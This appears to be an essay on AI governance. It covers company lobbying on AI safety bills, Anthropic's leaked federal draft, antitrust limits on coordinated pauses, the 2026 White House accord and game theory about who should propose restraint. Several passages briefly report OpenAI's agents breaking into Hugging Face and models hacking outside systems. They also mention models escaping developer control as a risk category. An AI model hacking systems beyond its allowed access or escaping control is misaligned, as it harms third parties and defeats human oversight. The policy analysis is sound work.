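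Amodei described his part in this in December 2026, in a long post on X that 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He believed that all the big AI companies hated the bill and that the governor would veto it unless at least one of them was neutral or better. So he spent hours a day on it for several weeks, drafting alternative versions himself, writing most of the letter proposing amendments, and trying to get other companies to soften their opposition. He says an investor threatened him in the manner of the mafia. He also blames safety advocates for provoking a lasting coalition against regulation by pushing too strong a bill.

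Anthropic's amendments did weaken the bill, but not quietly, because the company proposed them in a letter that soon became public. If Amodei is right that the big companies' opposition doomed the bill, OpenAI, Google and Meta bear much of the responsibility for the veto.

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to override state AI laws. OpenAI was proposing only voluntary cooperation with the federal government in their place, which makes its earlier preference for federal rules look less like support for rules. When California tried again that year with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal arrangements. Musk's record is also mixed, because his company xAI later sued to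 block another California law on the disclosure of training data.

Some critics call SB 53 weak. Amodei replies that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's authors had to compromise to get one more large company to be at least neutral. He says Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing Illinois's law, the strongest in the country. This fits the rule about compromise, since SB 53 left other states free to go further.

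Far more money has gone to the other side. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state laws and says it favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set aside $65 million for its own committees. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The money was their own, not OpenAI's, but a lawmaker could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI's policy statements or its president's donations better showed what the company wanted.

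### OpenAI asks for binding rules

In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. The company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huamani reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also said the company would argue for countries to use compatible ways of judging when to slow or halt AI development, and would accept slower progress as a result.

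The headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) is accurate if one compares OpenAI's request with its response to SB 1047, which also included outside audits, incident reports and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The change was perhaps less sudden than the headline suggests, because OpenAI (2026) had already put frontier safety and accountability at the top of its policy agenda in June.

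OpenAI's September statement did well on some points. In it, OpenAI supported tests that could hold back a release, which would cost the company money, and promised to keep supporting state legislation that strengthens safety. But the statement gave only headings, and nearly all the difficulty in writing such a law is in deciding who may block a model, on what evidence, and who pays the inspectors. OpenAI had yet to face the scrutiny a full draft would bring.

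### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Labs could pay the evaluators who checked them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

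Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would have preempted state law in broadly similar ways, but Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Its evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". A court deciding whether to block a model would have had to consider the harm to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. Mowshowitz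 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised to narrow the preemption but said that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without any preemption. He also said that the thresholds came straight from California law and that the power to halt a model is great enough to need safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse, since Hashim himself thinks the bill came from a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted.

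The thresholds come from California, where they mainly determine which risks a company must plan for and report. The draft used them to determine when anyone could stop a model, so the same figures excluded much more. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably not have met them, because it did little damage.

Amodei later defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block whatever it likes need not follow a rigorous process and may end up more lenient than one that must justify itself to a judge. That may sometimes be true, but American chemical regulation, which Cimino offered as a model for emergencies, is a discouraging example. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, and a court threw out most of the ban two years later because the agency had not justified it well enough. The agency hardly used its power to impose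 bans again for the next quarter of a century.

The draft also departed from Amodei's own proposals. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had based its approach on the Federal Aviation Administration. An aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe before selling it, whereas under the draft the government would have had to show that an AI model was dangerous. Amodei had also wanted any private evaluators to be "authorized and inspected" by the government. It is therefore hard to accept his claim in December that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what it published.

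He admitted two mistakes: the preemption was too broad, and the text looked like a complete bill when it was only part of one. He described it as not even a first draft and said he had not read it because it was not a major effort to pass a law. He would have read every word of a real bill twice, he said. Congressional offices that received the text had no way of knowing that the company's chief executive hadn't read it. But when it leaked, a company spokesperson said it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

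The draft failed the standard of good faith, though probably through carelessness rather than cynicism. Anthropic had published the framework behind the draft but not its text, parts of which were weaker than what Amodei had publicly asked for. The preemption was the worst part, because it would have stopped others from correcting the company's mistakes.

### Five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published the five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and the government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training as well as commercial release. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable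 model to build the next one. If a model became more capable without matching gains in safety, its developer could not train it further or deploy it. Federal law would mainly set minimum requirements, and states could go further in most areas.

Almost every change from the October draft went against Anthropic's commercial interest. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. The proposed law would make the company wait four to six times as long. A supporter of Cripps might ask why Anthropic was not already waiting 60 days, and part of the answer is that its rivals were not waiting at all.

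In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the principles still don't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a national law cannot achieve this without an international agreement. On that view, Anthropic has a duty to put more effort into diplomacy than it has so far.

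Amodei wrote his December post to answer Bullock, who had said that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei promised that Anthropic would support bills, or propose amendments, according to how well they fitted the five principles. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have said that AI will be a priority. A bill that let an agency halt a model first and defend its decision in court afterwards would test Amodei's promise well, because it would fit most of the principles but give the government more power over Anthropic than the company has so far wanted.

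## Agreements among companies compared with public law

Passing a law takes time, even when some of the companies it would bind support it. California's SB 53 took effect almost two years after its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, was introduced. A developer that expects danger sooner than that may want something quicker than a statute.

An AI developer seeking mutual restraint could make a private pact with its rivals. It could also join them in a pledge to a government, as six companies did at the White House in September 2026, or make an agreement with them under a special legal permission, which Congress or the regulators would have to grant first.

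| Instrument | Speed | Coverage | Penalty for a breach | Who decides | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pact | Days or weeks | Those who join | Retaliation by the others; no court enforces an illegal pact | The companies | They may never learn the terms |
| Pledge to a government | Weeks | Those who join | Embarrassment | The companies and some officials | They know the terms but cannot enforce them |
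| Permitted agreement | Months, once the permission exists | Those who join | Whatever the agreement provides; misuse forfeits the permission | The companies, within limits set by law | Officials can watch for harm to them |
| Statute | Usually years | Every company in the jurisdiction | Fines and court orders | Elected legislators | It protects them, and some can vote to change it |

### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

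Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, and a company that slows its AI development on its own has not made one, even if it hopes others will follow.

If a court finds that there was an agreement, it usually applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that the companies cannot offer a justification. These include price-fixing and agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has exactly the form of an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

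Even if a court chose the rule of reason, safety could fail as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. AI developers who say that competition makes their products dangerous would be making much the same argument.

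AI companies could try to distinguish their case from the engineers' by arguing that the engineers' clients could protect themselves to some extent, whereas an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from any of the companies. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently for this reason, but a company's lawyers would not want to rely on that. The plaintiffs could claim treble damages. If a pause made a subscription worth $10 less to each of 50 million customers, the loss would be $500 million and the award $1.5 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies.

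The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how it is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the problem. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but high risk if they all sign a contract to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments, notices and checks that would make rivals trust a pause are also the evidence that a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

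Such liability makes restraint harder in the assurance game, where two developers got 10 each if both paced and a lone racer got 7. If the threat of lawsuits takes 2 from each developer when both pace, they get 8 each, and each must be 80% sure that the other will pace before pacing is the better choice, up from 57%. If the threat takes 4, they get 6 each, which is less than the lone racer's 7, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

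European law is even more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The case shows why regulators distrust companies that agree to slow a technology down.

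Article 101 also allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and preserve a good deal of competition. In 1999 the Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, and counted the environmental benefit to society in their favour. Developers could argue that a pause would also benefit everybody. But they would have to explain how slowing technical development promotes progress, which it can do only if it makes a serious setback less likely.

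### What permission could look like

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue. During the 2020 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days. Such a letter offers some reassurance, though customers and state attorneys general can still sue. A developer that says antitrust law prevents it from agreeing to restraint should at least have applied for one.

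Existing statutes help with some kinds of cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), also by Felstead, discusses the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. Companies could probably use it to develop safety tests together. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to cover output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, last for a fixed time and are subject to review. A 2015 act already gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

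In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It would have protected companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay in developing, training or releasing AI. Their purpose would have had to be reducing certain serious risks, such as AI that helps to make weapons, escapes control or improves itself dangerously. The companies would have had to notify the Attorney General in writing beforehand, naming the risk and the proposed limits. If sued, they would have had to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely for that purpose.

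Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported legislation of this kind because uncertainty about the law deters legitimate cooperation. But the amendment required only notice, not approval, and it exempted the notices from disclosure, so the public, whom a delay was meant to protect, might never have learned what the companies had agreed to.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better model. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate under official supervision. An agreement to slow AI development could have similar supervision, a published text and an expiry date.

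Felstead notes that developers would hardly need permission to stop at a certain threshold if a statute ordered them all to, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

### Whether to wait for permission

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them, through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal standards but said "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust ..." (both quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

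Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about giving people confidence in safety work, and a company needs no waiver to let evaluators in or publish its test results. Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But the common speed limit Amodei wanted would require an agreement of the kind that section 1 of the Sherman Act may prohibit. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, but they tested only models they had already released.

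Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the lawsuit in Huamani's headline on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Suing on behalf of all such subscribers, they claimed that the essay and the rival executives' replies amounted to an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The claim looks weak, because in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege more than parallel conduct, and a few friendly posts about a slower pace committed nobody to anything. Still, the lawsuit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act, whatever the government's position.

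The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. Such an objection would have had little legal basis, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that restrict competition. Antitrust law may therefore excuse a developer for not signing a pact, but not for failing to lobby for a statute.

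In the autumn of 2026, American officials were hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the rules would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies collude. He was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows the administration taking a similar line in October. In Congress, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said in September that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

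Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation between competitors. He voted against his commission's withdrawal of its guidelines on the subject in December 2024. The commission and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry in February 2026, and by July they were revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance. Nearly all rejected a special exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the 1978 ruling might prevent even the agencies from weighing safety against competition. If so, guidance could do little to help companies agree to a pause.

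*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. A developer could easily answer that charge by asking for a statute instead, since Congress would then set the limits and the companies would have no reason to negotiate them in private. But the Trump administration didn't want a statute either, so the companies were left with pledges.

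### Earlier promises

OpenAI made an unusual commitment in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In principle, this would have ended the race at its most dangerous point, when the leader had the most reason to cut corners.

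The clause was still in the charter in March 2026, when Felstead warned that carrying it out might break antitrust law, since the rival would presumably have to agree to the assistance. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. The charter does not define a safety-conscious project or specify who decides whether one is close to success, so in 2026 OpenAI could praise Anthropic's safety proposals and keep competing with it without clearly violating the charter.

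A larger group of companies made a more precise promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

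On paper, the companies had made a conditional promise to stop, but each set its own thresholds. Many published a framework by the deadline or soon after, though xAI had only a draft and some others produced nothing comparable. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing detailed information about its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. No court or regulator could settle the dispute, because no law required the companies to keep such promises.

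The pledge had some lasting effect. By the time California's legislators wrote SB 53, most of the leading companies had already published frameworks, so none could plausibly say publishing one was impossible. A voluntary practice became a legal duty for large developers in a little over a year and a half.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

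1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well.
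4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature on the accord does not make these meetings lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. It is fairly safe, legally, for the companies to discuss how to test a model, but risky for them to discuss when to release one.

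The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no consequences for a company that breaks it, and the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). It also does not limit the pace of development.

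Basu adds that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A strong internal team and an alert board committee might have prevented that. But the accord sets no penalty for executives who ignore the new team as well.

The accord's commitments fall well short of embedded evaluators, but it was signed only 17 days after Amodei's essay and brought in Google, xAI and even Meta, despite Zuckerberg's dislike of joint action.

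### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried a similar approach after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In 1989 the main American trade association began requiring its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. The programme set no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

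Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable companies outside the programme and reduced their emissions more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined for the reputation and then done little, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

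Companies had not joined at random, so the members might have improved even more slowly without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013, with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They still found that the members' plants emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found Responsible Care had cut accidents by more than half.

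A likely reason for the difference is that an accident destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If AI companies behave the same way, the White House accord may work quite well at preventing embarrassing failures that drive away a developer's customers. It will probably work less well at reducing a small chance of a catastrophe that would harm everybody, the danger that prompted calls for restraint. The accord does at least include outside evaluators, which Responsible Care did not require until the 2000s.

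### Whether a pact is enough

Someone who judges agreements only by their results could say that a private pact might fulfil the duty. If every developer near the frontier joined and kept to the pact, the public would be as safe as under a statute with the same terms, and sooner. Concern for the public would then be no reason to wait for Congress.

A company can leave a pact whenever it likes, and it is most likely to do so when it would gain the most by leaving, for example when it is about to automate its own research. This is partly why the duty requires developers to lobby for binding rules. A pact also leaves the companies as judges in their own case, which the natural duty of justice requires them to end. And since a pact cannot bind a company that has not joined, a new competitor could undo it.

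Pacts are still useful because they can prepare the way for laws. They give legislators a text that companies have tried out, as the Seoul commitments did for California. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and the accord says that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations.

A pledge can also take the place of a law. Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump said that they should police themselves. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough to make a campaign for stricter rules not worth the trouble. They found some evidence of this in the United States, where toxic emissions fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups. They showed that this can benefit the public as well as the companies,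 because political campaigns are expensive. But people need to know roughly how much restraint they are getting, and under the accord the evaluators' findings may stay secret.

Whether signing counts towards the duty therefore depends largely on what a company does afterwards. Amodei signed and two months later proposed much stricter legislation, so signing did not replace his lobbying. A company that cited the accord as a reason to reject a bill would be using it to escape the duty. The signatories could remove most of the doubt by asking Congress to require the four layers as a minimum, with evaluators the companies do not choose. Except for the choice of evaluators, this would require nothing they have not already promised, and a signatory that opposed it would have to explain which of its promises it wanted to keep voluntary.

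## Whether the leading developer must propose first

Someone has to be the first to propose a pact among companies or a bill for Congress. The leading developer seems the obvious candidate, but in late 2026 it was hard to say which company was leading.

### Four ways to lead

Anthropic and OpenAI were level in model quality. Both companies' best public models scored about 174 on a capability index from Epoch AI, a research institute, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. By OpenAI's own measure, it also had an unreleased model better than anything it sold, and its rivals may well have had one too.

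Anthropic led on revenue, earning at a rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh has OpenAI heading for about $70 billion, while Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts it at $50 billion. Anthropic's lead was new. At the start of the year it had less than a third of the two companies' combined revenue, according to figures in Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

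Google owned the most computing power, about a quarter of all that chipmakers had sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* But most frontier developers run their models on chips they don't own. Google had agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its chips, with no right to take them back. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed this deal for Google's fall to fifth place in the AI race in July, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026).

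Influence is harder to measure than other kinds of leadership, but Anthropic seems to have led in influence too, at least on slowing AI. Amodei's September essay won public agreement from three rivals within a day, which Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called a rare moment.

Which kind of leadership matters depends on why the leader is supposed to go first.

### Why the leader might owe more

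One reason for the leader to propose first is that it can give up some of its lead to take more precautions. People who worry about AI often say that a company should use its lead to make time for safety work, and the race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could work. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3. If the teams are complete enemies, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.3 before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. If their enmity is half as great, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. If the teams are equally capable, neither can raise its safety level above zero without giving the other a reason to cut precautions and overtake.

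This argument depends on model quality, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were about equally good. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had just postponed training its next model by six weeks, a delay that would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

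Anthropic's finances also left it less room to slow down than its revenue suggests. It had committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, more than it was earning. A company with such bills needs to keep growing, even if it is far ahead of its rivals.

A second argument is that the leader contributes most to the pace of development. Rivals learn from its models and try to match them, so a slower leader would give them less to match. Spending also affects the pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year.

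The leader's offer may also be more credible because the leader gives up more. A company in fifth place gives up nothing it has when it proposes a limit on the most capable models. But in September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, Anthropic sacrificed little by proposing it. To gain credibility this way, a leader has to offer terms that would require it to give something up even if everybody kept to them, or make a sacrifice before the others agree.

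### Moving first in the assurance game

The last argument is that the leader's move can settle what everyone else expects. In the earlier assurance game, each developer gets 10 if both pace and 4 if both race, while a lone racer gets 7 and a lone pacer gets 0. If the leader chooses first and the follower sees its choice, the follower does best to copy it. The leader can foresee this, so it expects 10 from pacing and 4 from racing. It therefore paces, and the follower does the same.

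When the two chose simultaneously, each had to be more than 57% sure that the other would pace. In the new game, the leader may still have doubts, because the follower might race whatever the leader does. If q is the chance that the follower will pace if the leader does, pacing brings the leader 10q on average and racing brings 4, so pacing is better when q is above 40%. The leader needs less confidence than before because it can no longer hope to get 7 by racing against a rival that paces.

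So far the result would be the same if the follower moved first, but the leader's margin changes that. Suppose the leader would still get 3 if it paced alone, because it started ahead. Pacing then brings it 10q + 3(1 − q), which is more than 4 when q is above one seventh, or about 14%. A follower with no margin would still need q to be above 40%.

Going first doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader paces, the follower will see this and race, for a payoff of 12 to the leader's 0. A leader that expects this should propose a binding rule and slow down substantially only when the rule applies to both developers. In Chicken, going first makes things worse. The leader does best by racing, which earns it 12 because the follower will then pace to avoid a catastrophe.

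The follower also has to see the leader act. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise may prove nothing in a game like the assurance game. A developer that intends to race gets 7 if its rival paces and 4 if its rival races, so it would promise to pace whether or not it meant to. An essay by a chief executive is therefore weaker evidence than a delay that rivals can observe, though rivals can learn from the essay what to match.

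Some experimental evidence supports leading by example. In *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Werner Güth and colleagues (2007) compared groups in which one member contributed to a common fund before the others with groups in which everyone chose at once. The groups with a leader gave more, even though each person could have earned more by giving nothing. But when groups had to install a leader themselves, only a minority managed to do so.

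### Objections to a special duty

The leader also has the most to lose. Customers and investors pay for the best model, and if the leader slows down alone, it may lose them to the runner-up. This is a fairly good reason not to slow down first, but it hardly counts against proposing first, because the leader can offer to slow down on condition that its rivals do and gives up little until they accept.

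Rivals may suspect that a leading developer that proposes restraint wants to preserve its lead. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 and the follower's 90, and a speed limit allows each to gain two points a month. After five months they score 110 and 100, and the follower is still ten points behind. If the rule made the leader wait at 100 but let others advance to that level at the same rate, the follower would catch up in five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is closer to the second rule, because it applies only after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier".

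A company that is behind may also know more about the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI was in the best position to find out why. In his reply to Amodei, which the blogger Manton Reece quotes, Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. If only the leader had to propose restraint, OpenAI could have gone on discussing it privately.

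The most serious objection is that a duty on the leader gives every other developer an excuse to wait, and if they all wait, the race continues. In late 2026 even the leading companies could have used this excuse, because each could have argued that another was ahead. Anthropic could have pointed to Google's chips, Google to Anthropic's revenue, and OpenAI to either.

### Freezing the race or catching up

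People are just as suspicious when a developer that is behind calls for restraint, because a pause would give it time to catch up. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched xAI that July. If a call for restraint is always a bid to stay ahead or catch up, no developer can make one sincerely. It is more useful to ask whether the developer would accept its own terms if it and its rival changed places.

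Amodei's call in September fits the suspicion about freezing the ranking better than the one about catching up, because Anthropic was already well ahead of OpenAI in revenue and its models were at least competitive. In 2023, when Anthropic was far behind, he thought a pause made little sense, and he asked for a slower pace once it was in front. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Amodei gives technical reasons for changing his mind, but the timing also suited his company.

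Anthropic was also about to go public. 锦缎 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *阿莫迪的响指*, argues that the company's growth was slowing and that the essay let it present the slowdown as a choice. The figures give this some support. Anthropic's annual revenue rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026 but rose by only about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, though that is still very fast for a company its size. 锦缎 also argues that when competitors jointly ask to be slowed down, either there is real danger ahead or the front-runner wants to make its lead permanent, and suspects that both are true.

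Karpf (2026) writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and that the AI industry will not demand harsh penalties for itself. His most pointed evidence is that Amodei did not delay the share sale.

A delay would have been a costly signal, but Anthropic went public in November without one. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced the postponed training run and proposed a law that would slow Anthropic more than its own rules did, which is harder to explain as a search for advantage. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives little sign that restraint hurt Anthropic much with its shareholders.

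Amodei's strategy of pulling competitors along by example, which he calls a "race to the top", assumes that conscience and self-interest can be aligned. In his November essay, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise whatever practices they think Anthropic wants praised, which would mislead the other companies.

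Amodei and Karpf may both be right, but about different practices. Competition can spread a practice that job applicants or customers value, such as good security, but it is much less likely to spread a slower pace of development, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A race to the top can therefore supplement a binding rule on speed but can't replace it.

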